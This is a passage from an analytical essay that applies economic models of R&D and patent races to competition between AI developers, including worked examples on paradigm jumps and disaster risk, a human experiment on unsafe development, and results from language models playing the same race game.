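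A follower that stays in still has to decide what to work on. Suppose one research path has a 50% chance of producing an advance this year and another has a 45% chance. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) assumes that a path either works or fails for everyone who tries it. If the follower copies the leader and takes the 50% path, both advance or neither does. The follower has the best available chance of progress, but the gap never closes.

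If the leader takes the 50% path and the follower takes the 45% path, their results are independent:

- The follower alone succeeds with probability 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, and the gap closes by one step.
- The leader alone succeeds with probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, and the gap widens by one step.
- In the remaining half of cases, the gap stays the same.

The follower may prefer the less promising path even though that path is more likely to widen the gap than to close it. A follower that is far behind gains more from moving a step closer than it loses from falling another step back. If a step closer is worth 10 and a step back is worth −5, the less promising path has an expected value of 0.225 × 10 − 0.275 × 5 = 0.875, while copying the leader has an expected value of 0.

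The leader wants to copy the follower, since it has more to lose from a smaller lead than to gain from a larger one. Each side therefore loses by being predictable. With the numbers above, and if every gain for the follower is an equal loss for the leader, the leader takes the 50% path 65% of the time and the follower takes it 35% of the time. The gap grows on average because the follower works on the worse path more often than the leader does. Economists call this increasing dominance.

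Cabral uses the example of two laboratories searching for better superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, to illustrate the assumption that rivals on the same path get the same result. Whether a ceramic works depends on the ceramic, not on who tests it. The model's conclusion still holds if skill also matters, provided that rivals' results are more alike when they take the same path than when they take different ones, and equally alike whichever path they share.

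Other conditions are stricter. The two paths must be almost equally promising, because if one is much better, both firms take it. Either the leader must be far ahead, or the rewards and the firms' patience must meet certain conditions. The firms must also choose without seeing each other's choice. Cabral suspects that seeing the follower's choice first would help the leader keep its lead, and that seeing the leader's choice first would help the follower catch up.

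The result also depends on having only two competitors. In a sailing race between two boats, the leading boat can protect its position by copying the other's course. With several rivals, it cannot copy them all, and its best strategy is much harder to work out. An AI leader with several close rivals on different paths has the same difficulty.

### How far behind a follower will gamble

A path may also differ from the leader's in how much its results vary. A steady program might deliver a year's progress every year, while a risky one delivers either three years' progress or none. In *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses the steady program and the follower, with nothing to lose, chooses the risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches a similar result for a two-stage race. When two paths require the same effort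 on average, the follower is more likely to choose the riskier one.

*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson 2004, published in a journal in 2007) isolates the effect of variance by letting players change how much the gap between them fluctuates but not its average movement. Players who care enough about the future take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. The rewards have an upper and a lower limit, so a player near the bottom has little left to lose and a player near the top has little left to gain. When neither is far ahead, both may take risks, including the leader, and one of them then quickly becomes dominant.

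Players in that model can never quit, but *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) lets them. The title refers to the long, desperate throw a losing American football team makes at the end of a game. Each player pays a cost for as long as it stays, and only the player in front can finish. A follower using the safe method moves at the same speed as the leader and never gets in front, so it would pay that cost for nothing. The follower therefore either gambles or quits, which is why it will gamble even on a method that is slower on average.

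Suppose again that the prize is 100, the cost is 5 a year, the leader finishes at a rate of 0.2 a year and the discount rate is 5%. The safe method yields one unit of progress a year. The risky method yields the same on average, with a standard deviation of one unit over a year. In Liu's model, the follower then gambles until it is 2.0 units behind, or two years of the leader's normal progress, and quits at that point.

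Changing the numbers shows what keeps the follower in the race:

- If the standard deviation is half as large, the follower quits at 1.0 units. If it is zero, any lead makes the follower quit, as in ε-preemption.
- If the prize is twice as large, the follower stays until it is 3.0 units behind.
- If the leader finishes at a rate of 0.4 a year, the follower stays until 2.2 units, because the prize comes sooner. At a rate of 2 a year, it quits at 1.8 units, because the race will probably end before a gamble can pay off.

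A method's unpredictability can keep a follower in the race even if the method is no better than the leader's. This fits a trailing developer that bets on a new paradigm without expecting the bet to succeed. But a developer that expects the race to end within months has little time for such a bet, which limits the argument.

The leader's response depends on how much faster the risky method is, on average, than the safe one. If it is no faster, the leader never uses it while ahead. If it is at least 22% faster, both players always use it, given the original numbers. In between, the leader uses it only when the follower is close to quitting, because one lucky advance could end the competition.

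A large gap can also push a follower onto a new path by making the leader's path expensive. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) models a follower that chooses between two methods. With the standard method, the follower must first reproduce the leader's knowledge, so its costs rise with the gap. A "crazy" method succeeds less often for the same effort, but its cost doesn't depend on the gap. Success with either method puts the follower in front. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the crazy method and keeps using it until it succeeds.

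Andrews' example also comes from superconductors. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected organic compounds to give the best results. Bednorz and Müller, two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, were not experts in organic compounds, and that field would have become harder to learn as it advanced. They tried a different class of materials, perovskites, and found one that superconducted at a far higher temperature than the previous record.

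A follower that falls far behind becomes discouraged and eventually stops unless it has the crazy method, which keeps it working however large the gap becomes. But in Andrews' simulations, making the crazy method cheaper also reduces both firms' effort when the gap is small. Falling behind hurts the follower less because it has another way forward, and the leader gains less from a large lead because it no longer discourages its rival. A possible paradigm jump could similarly make a close AI race less frantic while keeping a distant follower active. However, firms in Andrews' model cannot cut safety, so lower effort means only less spending on research.

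### When experience holds the leader back

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains why a leading nation may not adopt a new technology itself. The new technology is often less productive at first than the old one, which the leader has experience using. The leading nation also pays higher wages, so it cannot afford a method that starts out worse.

Suppose wages are 1.5 in the leading nation and 1 in the trailing nation. A worker in the leading nation produces 10 units with the old technology, and a worker in the trailing nation produces 4. Neither nation has used the new technology, and a worker in either would produce 8 units with it.

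| Labor cost of one unit | Old technology | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Leading nation | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Trailing nation | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Firms in the leading nation keep the old technology, while firms in the trailing nation adopt the new one and undercut them. The trailing nation then gets better at the new technology with practice, while the old technology has little room left for improvement. If the trailing nation's workers eventually make 12 units each, it has overtaken the leader. Brezis and colleagues think something similar happened in the 18th century, when the Dutch, who led in shipping, banking and trade, showed little interest in cotton spinning and the poorer English took it up.

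They list four conditions for this kind of leapfrogging:

- Wages are much higher in the leading nation.
- Experienced producers find the new technology unproductive at first.
- Experience with the old technology helps little with the new one.
- The new technology can eventually become much more productive than the old.

A paradigm jump in AI would, by definition, largely meet the condition about experience. The other conditions are less certain to hold, and the argument carries over only partly from nations to companies. In the model, every firm in a nation benefits from what any of them learns, so no firm has a reason to accept poor results now to gain experience. An AI developer keeps much of what it learns and can treat early losses as an investment. Still, a leader may give up more revenue than a follower to try a new approach, because it could otherwise use its chips to serve paying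 customers.

Economists also disagree about whether an established firm will try harder than a newcomer to invent the next technology. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines a firm's incentive to innovate as its profit if it invests in research minus its profit if it doesn't. The disagreement stems from different assumptions about what happens to the established firm if it doesn't invest.

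In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an established monopolist would innovate before its rivals. Suppose the monopolist would earn 100 if it controlled both the old and new technologies. If a newcomer obtained the new one, competition would leave the monopolist with 30 and the newcomer with 40. The monopolist gains 70 by getting the new technology first and the newcomer gains only 40, so the monopolist is willing to spend more. According to Brezis and colleagues, this result holds under complete certainty, where the monopolist knows that its rival will develop the new technology if it doesn't.

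Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty can reverse the result. Suppose the new technology would give its inventor the whole market, worth 10 a year, and the established firm currently earns 5 a year. Either firm ends up with nothing if the other succeeds first. Until one succeeds, the established firm keeps earning 5 a year while the newcomer earns nothing. The established firm therefore has less reason to hurry, even though it knows its income will eventually end. Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* models a series of innovations in which a more inventive challenger soon replaces each temporary monopolist.

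Reinganum's argument fits a paradigm jump better, since nobody knows when one will come and a successful one could make the old products obsolete. Gilbert and Newbery's fits the race to scale up a known method, where developers can roughly predict what more spending will achieve. Together they suggest that a leader would defend its position well between jumps and less well when a jump arrives. Economists can look for this pattern in industries such as hard disk drives.

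A leader could also let others take the research risk, then buy the result. Salant (1982), commenting on Gilbert and Newbery's article, pointed out that their argument assumes firms can't sell patents. If they can, newcomers that are better at research always win the patent race, and the established firm can buy the technology afterwards instead of outspending them.

### What a disaster would change

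A follower in a patent race can always limit its losses by quitting, unless the winner's technology could cause a disaster that would also harm firms that had quit. In Liu's race, the possibility of such a disaster would not change anyone's behavior if the disaster were equally likely whoever won. The race ends at the same rate whether or not the follower stays, so quitting would not make the follower safer.

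In the two-stage race, a second firm does affect the timing. After the basic discovery, the leader working alone needs another five years on average. If a jump sends it back to the discovery stage and the follower stays out, it needs an average of 15 years. If the follower returns, the discovery stage takes half as long, and the average falls to 10 years. The jump therefore delays the finished technology even if the follower returns. The extra years could make the technology safer if researchers used them to learn how to control the new approach.

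This assumes that firms buy speed only with money, as they do in all of these models. In the race with hidden progress, the leader took two steps 70% of the time and paid 15 instead of 5 for them. If it could take the second step by skipping safety tests instead, the same fear of a rival whose progress it cannot see would lead it to skip them.

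## Adding a possible paradigm jump to the two-player AI race

The AI race models include a shared disaster but no paradigm jump, while the leapfrogging models include changes of approach but no disaster. The worked examples below combine the two. They are original calculations that apply published formulas to invented numbers, so whether a result rises or falls is more informative than its exact size.

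### A jump that redraws both capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues found that when two developers know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster is 1 − D/e, where D is the gap between them and e is enmity. Suppose enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to μ = 1. A gap of 0.6 then gives a 40% risk, and a gap of 0.2 gives 80%.

Now suppose that a paradigm jump wipes out both developers' old advantages before they choose their safety levels. Each receives a new random capability from the same range, and both see the results. A new gap of D has a probability density of 2(μ − D)/μ², so small gaps are more likely than large ones. Multiplying this density by the risk at each gap, and adding up over all gaps from 0 to e, gives an average risk of

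e/μ − e²/(3μ²), for e up to μ.

When both are 1, the average risk is 67%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives a formula for any number of developers, which reduces to this one when there are two.

The jump therefore makes the race more dangerous when the gap between the two developers is large and less dangerous when it is small. At an enmity of 1, the threshold is a gap of 1/3, which is also the average gap after a redraw.

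The result also depends on what the developers can see. If neither learns its new capability before choosing how careful to be, the risk is 1 − μ/(2e), or 50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which routes would lead there. A new paradigm could put developers back in it. If each developer sees only its own new capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/2 and the risk is again 67%. (The formula that Armstrong and colleagues printed for this case gives 83%, but it doesn't match the integral it is supposed to solve.)

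| Situation | Risk at an enmity of 1 | Risk at an enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No jump, known gap of 0.6 | 40% | 0% |
| No jump, known gap of 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| Jump, both developers see both capabilities | 67% | 42% |
| Jump, each developer sees only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Jump, neither developer sees either capability | 50% | 0% |

Uncertainty similarly discourages racing in Roussel and colleagues' model. When they doubled the uncertainty about the technology, pausing became rational in more situations because neither state could be sure that a sprint would win.

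A jump may also leave the leader with part of its advantage, such as its compute. If each developer's new capability is the average of its old one and a random draw, a gap of 0.6 leads to an average risk of 69%, slightly more than after a complete redraw. The leader's remaining advantage is too small to discourage its rival, and luck is less likely to put either developer far ahead.

Newcomers increase the risk. If a jump lets five developers compete on equal terms, the risk is 83% when they all see each other's capabilities and 80% when nobody sees any.

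### When hope makes a trailing developer wait

In these examples, the jump happens before anyone chooses a safety level, so expecting it doesn't affect that choice. Expecting a jump matters when a trailing developer must act before it knows whether the jump will come. Suppose that, on Stafford and colleagues' payoff scale, winning is worth 0, losing −0.8 and a disaster −1.

The trailing developer can gamble now by rushing out an unsafe system. It then has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of losing to the leader. The gamble's expected value is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.58.

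The trailing developer can also wait for the jump. If the jump never comes, the leader wins and the trailing developer gets −0.8. If it comes, there is a 5% chance of disaster, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win. The trailing developer's expected payoff if the jump comes is therefore 0.05 × (−1) + 0.475 × (−0.8) = −0.43.

If the trailing developer gives the jump a probability of q, waiting is worth −0.8 + 0.37q. Waiting is better than gambling when q is above 0.22/0.37, or about 59%. A developer that gives the jump a 50% chance therefore gambles, which creates a 10% risk of disaster. One that gives it a 70% chance waits, and if its estimate is right, the risk of disaster is 3.5%.

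The developer's patience depends on the leader winning at once if the gamble fails. Suppose instead that the developer can still wait for the jump after a failed gamble. If W is the value of waiting, gambling is then worth −0.1 + 0.6W, which is better than W whenever W is below −0.25. W is never above −0.43, so the developer gambles however likely it thinks the jump is. At a 70% chance of a jump, the total risk rises to 12%, because the developer takes the danger of the gamble and, if it fails, the danger of the next race.

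The hope of a paradigm jump thus makes a developer careful only if rushing now would make it lose its place in the next race. A failed launch might have that effect by using up the developer's money, driving away its researchers or leading a government to shut it down. A developer with a rich parent company is more likely to survive a failure, so it has less reason to wait.

Three other changes to the example affect the developer's choice:

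- **Enmity.** If losing costs 0.4 instead of 0.8, the developer waits when it gives the jump more than a 38% chance. If losing costs 0.25 or less, it never gambles.
- **Position after the jump.** If the developer expects to win less than about 30% of the races that follow a jump without a disaster, it gambles even when it is certain that the jump will come.
- **Timing.** The jump must arrive before the leader finishes. If each event is equally likely at any moment, and the leader needs three years on average, the trailing developer waits only if it expects the jump within about two years on average.

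A trailing developer that believes a new paradigm will eventually arrive, but expects the leader to win first, therefore has the same reason to gamble as one that expects no jump at all.

### Hurrying to finish before the jump

A leader that is far ahead has more to lose from a jump. In the redraw example, with an enmity of 1, a leader's expected payoff equals its gap if there is no jump, and is 0.17 after a redraw that both sides can see. A leader with a gap of 0.6 therefore loses most of its expected payoff, while one with a gap of 0.2 loses very little. Stafford and colleagues expect players with a temporary advantage to take greater risks to exploit it while it lasts.

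Suppose the jump would take 1.5 years on average and the leader would take three years to finish safely. The jump then has a two-thirds chance of coming first, so the trailing developer waits. The leader could halve its time to 1.5 years by skipping tests, which would give its system a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If it did, the jump would have only a 50% chance of coming first, and the trailing developer would do better to gamble.

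| Leader | Trailing developer | Leader's payoff | Trailing developer's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace | Waits | −0.287 | −0.553 | 3.3% |
| Hurries | Waits | −0.265 | −0.625 | 7.5% |
| Keeps its pace | Gambles | −0.340 | −0.580 | 10% |
| Hurries | Gambles | −0.400 | −0.592 | 16% |

If the trailing developer can see the leader's pace before deciding what to do, the leader does better to keep its pace and accept that the jump may come. If the leader hurries, the trailing developer loses hope of a jump and gambles. Hurrying helps the leader only if the trailing developer doesn't notice and keeps waiting.

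A leader may also hurry after its rival has found the new approach. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model two firms that can either develop a product with an old technology or look for a faster one. Suppose development takes ten years on average with the old technology and two with the new one. If the search for the new technology takes five years on average, both firms start by looking for it. Once one firm has found it, the other gives up the search and puts all its resources into the old technology, hoping to finish before its rival does. If the search takes only three years on average, a firm keeps looking even after its rival has succeeded, and if it takes seven, neither firm looks.

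In this model, neither firm starts ahead, and speed has no effect on safety. But the result suggests that a leader is most likely to rush the old approach when a rival has just found a better one that would take the leader a long time to copy.

### Copying the rival or investing in both approaches

The leader can protect itself by copying the trailing developer's approach, as in Cabral's model. In an AI race, this can remove the trailing developer's reason to be patient.

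In the same example, with a two-thirds chance of a jump and a leader that keeps its pace, the trailing developer waits only if it expects to win at least 45% of the races that follow a jump without a disaster. If the leader has copied the new approach so well that the trailing developer would win only 20% of those races, the trailing developer gambles at once. The risk of disaster then rises from 3.3% to 10%, and the leader's payoff falls from −0.287 to −0.340. The leader can therefore insure itself a little against a jump in public, but too much insurance leaves it worse off.

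Copying would have the opposite effect on a trailing developer that had nothing to rush out. It would quit because it had no hope of winning now or later. In the example, however, losing is already almost as bad as a disaster, so the developer gambles if doing so gives it more than a 2.5% chance of winning.

Copying also makes the two developers' systems more alike. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more closely correlated, and that a firm may delay to learn from its rival's experience. A leader that lets the trailing developer test a new approach first could therefore release a safer version, as long as coming second would not harm it too much.

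Investing in both approaches reduces the leader's exposure to a paradigm jump but slows its main project. In the redraw example, with an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.6 and a 50% chance of a jump, the leader expects a payoff of 0.38 if it invests only in its main project. If it can give up 0.1 of its current gap to guarantee a gap of 0.3 after a jump, its expected payoff rises to 0.40, but the average risk of disaster also rises, from 53% to 60%.

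A redraw sometimes puts the trailing developer far ahead, which is bad for the old leader but good for the public, because the new leader can be careful. The insurance replaces this outcome with a moderate lead that still leaves room for competition. If the insurance guaranteed a gap of 0.5 instead, the risk would fall to 50%. Insurance therefore makes the race safer only when it preserves a large lead.

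The developers could also agree in advance to make winning less important. Bova and colleagues studied a windfall clause, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If both developers pledge half the prize and consider a donation of the whole prize 40% as bad as a disaster, the clause reduces the effective enmity from 1 to 0.625. After a redraw that both can see, the clause lowers the risk from 67% to 49% and raises each developer's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.28.

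Bova and colleagues found that firms rarely want to leave such an agreement once they learn each other's capabilities, so a paradigm jump need not end it. The weak point is enforcement, since the winner may be powerful enough to keep the money.

### When the jump makes safety research obsolete

So far, a jump has changed the developers' positions, but it may also make safety harder to achieve by making existing tests and monitoring tools useless. Tan assumes that players learn to make systems safe over time. After τ years, a system works as intended with probability 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, this probability reaches 86% after four years. If a jump then resets τ to zero, the probability is 39% a year later.

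In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer that must redo its safety work gives up more speed to reach the same level of safety. If it must give up twice as much, μ falls from 1 to 0.5. The risk after a redraw is then 83% when both developers see the new capabilities and 75% when neither does. A jump that both can see therefore no longer lowers the risk even in a close race, where it was 80% before the jump.

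Obsolete safety research also makes the trailing developer less willing to wait. In the gamble-or-wait example, the chance of disaster after a jump was 5%. If that chance is 20% instead, the developer waits only when it thinks the jump is more than 79% likely. If the chance of disaster is 30% or more, the developer never waits.

Patience may not even be desirable in this case. A developer that gives the jump a 90% chance still waits when the new approach has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If its estimate of the jump is right, waiting creates a total disaster risk of 18%, compared with 10% from gambling on the old approach.

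The best hope may then be a pause after the jump. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the safety threshold always rises, but their formulas also show how firms would respond if a jump suddenly lowered it. Two tied firms that had been pacing would then be above the threshold. They could pause until safety research caught up, but their existing systems would remain dangerous in the meantime. If the wait is too long, the firms prefer to race, because they are in danger either way and earn more by advancing.

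The following figures use the growth, safety and discount rates from their example of a leader that considers slowing down, and assume a constant hazard above the threshold. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms pause if safety research needs up to 0.12 units of time to catch up. At a hazard of 0.6, they pause for no more than 0.04 units. A small setback for safety research may therefore lead to a pause, but a large one ends the developers' restraint when they understand their systems least. Stafford and colleagues quote the researchers Geist and Lohn, who expect the greatest danger in a "break-in period" right after AI gains a new capability.

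### When developers hide their progress

In the example where the leader can hurry, secrecy removes the stable outcome. If the trailing developer trusted the leader to keep its pace, it would wait, and the leader would gain by hurrying in secret. If the trailing developer expected the leader to hurry, it would gamble, but the leader has no reason to hurry against a rival that is gambling.

In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random. The leader hurries 45% of the time and the trailing developer gambles 27% of the time. Both developers expect a worse result than when the leader's pace is visible, and the risk of disaster is 7.2% rather than 3.3%.

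This race is more dangerous when the developers' pace is hidden, because the trailing developer can't see when the leader isn't hurrying. In the redraw example, hiding capabilities made the race safer. Outside inspectors could in principle reveal whether a developer is skipping tests without revealing how capable its systems are.

A new approach is probably easier to hide than an expansion of the old one, because a small team can work on it without building a new data center. This makes any agreement to stop harder to check. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, when one firm stops for good, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. If detection is too slow, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. Faster detection allows firms to stop together, but it can also give each a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

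Firms also can't time their responses well when discoveries are hidden. In Kim and Poggi's model, a firm that can't see its rival's research can't switch back to the old technology when the rival finds the new one. It either keeps looking for the new technology or, after a while, moves some resources to the old one as a precaution. Patents might encourage disclosure, but firms still hide a discovery when winning is valuable enough and the law strongly protects an inventor that kept its work secret against a rival's patent. *Preemption Games with Private Information* likewise finds that stronger patent rights need not lead to more disclosure.

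Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found a danger and can publish proof of it. A warning helps outsiders protect themselves, but it also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory has made an advance.

Suppose that 60% of laboratories that find such a danger are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the laboratory is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and a less advanced one loses 1. If publishing a warning is worth 2.3, before subtracting the effort of preparing it, Ding's formulas imply that the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories publish only 44% as often as less advanced ones because they have more to lose.

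In this model, a rival speeds up only because it can still catch up. If the lead were insurmountable, news of progress would discourage it. A trailing developer that hopes for a paradigm jump could therefore respond to a warning about a new approach by joining the pursuit instead of giving up. Ding nevertheless found that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident when the laboratory's only reward is greater safety, because it then publishes a warning only if the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival.

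### Predictions to test

Researchers can test these results by running experiments and by studying earlier technology races and the behavior of AI developers. For each condition, the table gives the expected change compared with a similar race in which the condition does not hold.

| Condition | Trailing developer's safety | Leader's safety | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump levels a race with a wide gap | Lower | Lower | Higher |
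| A jump levels a race with a narrow gap | Higher | Higher | Lower, unless safety becomes much more expensive |
| The trailing developer expects a jump before the leader finishes, and rushing now would cost it its place afterwards | Higher | Unchanged if its pace is visible | Lower, unless the new approach is much more dangerous |
| The trailing developer expects a jump, but could rush now and still compete afterwards | Unchanged: it still rushes | Unchanged | Slightly higher |
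| The trailing developer expects a jump only after the leader has probably finished | Unchanged | Unchanged | Little change |
| The leader openly copies the new approach | Lower if the trailing developer has a system to rush out; otherwise it quits | Unchanged | Higher if the trailing developer rushes, lower if it quits |
| The leader can hurry in secret | Lower some of the time | Lower some of the time | Higher |
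| The jump makes existing safety research obsolete | Lower | Lower, unless a short pause is enough to catch up | Higher |

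## Laboratory races: do people who fall behind choose unsafe development?

An online experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, comes closest to testing these predictions on people. Pairs of participants played rival companies that could move faster by developing unsafely. Participants tended to develop unsafely after their rival did, but the evidence that falling behind made them less safe is much weaker than the title suggests.

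### The race model behind the experiment

The experiment is based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers race through a number of steps towards a large prize and earn a small income on the way. A safe developer pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. The developers follow simple rules, such as "always safe", "always unsafe" or "start safe, then copy the rival", rather than working out their best move, and they tend to adopt the rules of more successful players.

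In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, so each expects s(1 − p) times as much per round. They would therefore both do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If half of all rivals are safe and half are unsafe, an unsafe developer expects 3s(1 − p) times as much as one that is always safe. Unsafe rules therefore tend to spread unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

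If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones.

Han and colleagues also considered setbacks in which an unsafe developer's failure destroys a safe rival's earnings as well as its own. In a short race, the thresholds stay the same, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. In a long race, where income matters more, these setbacks make unsafe development more common, because being safe no longer protects a developer from its rival's failure.

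In this model, neither developer starts ahead and none of the rules depends on who is leading, so it doesn't predict how a developer will react to falling behind.

### How the experiment worked

In each round, both participants chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Participants could see each other's earlier moves and progress.

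Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which erased everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything.

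Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onward.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that participants would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choices in a separate lottery task did not predict how they raced. Choosing Unsafe this often hurt players in the 90% group, where two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

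Participants with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But the researchers added this group after seeing that people's behavior differed from the researchers' original model. South Africans made up 69% of this group, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%, so the lower risk may not explain the whole difference. The difference is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

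### The rival's last move and the player's position

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory results are less reliable, because researchers who try many comparisons will find some patterns by chance.

The strongest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the two full versions of the regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move was 0.640 (p = 0.001) without controlling for each player's first move and 0.607 (p = 0.002) with that control. The second coefficient multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. These figures apply to players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rival. Since Unsafe paid the same extra amount per round whatever the rival did, these players were probably protecting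 their chance of the prize or retaliating.

The evidence on position is much weaker. The coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.238 without the first move (p = 0.113) and −0.296 with it (p = 0.048). The negative coefficients mean players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind, but only the second is statistically significant at the 5% level, and only narrowly.

Both coefficients apply only when the two players had just chosen Safe. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the regression adds an interaction term of 0.466 to the −0.296, which reverses the effect. Adding up the coefficients in this way gives four results:

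| Moves in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead | Who is more likely to choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | A player who is behind |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | A player who is behind, slightly |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | A player who is ahead |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | A player who is ahead |

The last three figures combine several uncertain estimates, so even their signs could be wrong. In regressions without interaction terms, the coefficient for position is positive but not significant at the 5% level. The preregistered type of regression gives −0.286, which is also not significant (p = 0.064).

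Choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so people who habitually choose it are more likely to be leading. This could hide a real tendency to take risks after falling behind. The regressions adjust for a player's first and latest moves, but these capture only part of such a habit. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients don't show what caused the players' choices.

Even a clear effect of position would be hard to interpret, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. A player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe without risk and collect 1.4 extra points per round, whereas Stafford and colleagues' frustrated laggard becomes reckless because it can still win.

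With a maximum risk of 90%, a player could even score more by staying behind. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who did the same would tie and expect about 7 points, while one who chose Safe once and Unsafe from then on would finish half a step behind, avoid any setback and expect about 17 points. In a real race, coming second wouldn't protect a developer from a shared disaster.

### Language models in the same race

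In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models played the same game against copies of themselves. They also reran the earlier regression on the human data and got almost identical coefficients. This confirms the calculation but doesn't replicate the experiment with new participants.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 also chose it less often than people did, at 22% and 33%.

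The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk. It also includes predictions from a model of imitation. Fernández Domingos and Han built that model by adding a fourth rule, "start with Unsafe, then copy the rival", to the three rules of Han and colleagues.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, strong imitation | 99% | 98% | 2% |
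| People, from round two | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The imitation model predicts that players will suddenly switch to safety at the highest risk, but people did not. The model fits their behavior better when its players copy success only weakly and often change rules at random. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the original prediction, because it chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

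People also varied more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues identified 11 common patterns in the first five rounds of players' races. People produced all 11, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fit one of two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but about half of its races fit no common pattern, so a similar average doesn't mean that a model plays like a person.

The models did not respond to falling behind in the same way either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Pham and colleagues think this happened because frequent Unsafe moves had put the model in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on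 its position.

Some of these choices may come from confusion about the game. When the team tested an older, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. The team did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, several of which are also small. More capable models might keep track of the race better and play differently.

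### Do those furthest behind take the most risk?

Sports provide evidence with higher stakes and many more competitors. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studies weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has six attempts and announces a weight before each one. A heavier weight improves the score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announcement shows how much risk the athlete is willing to take.

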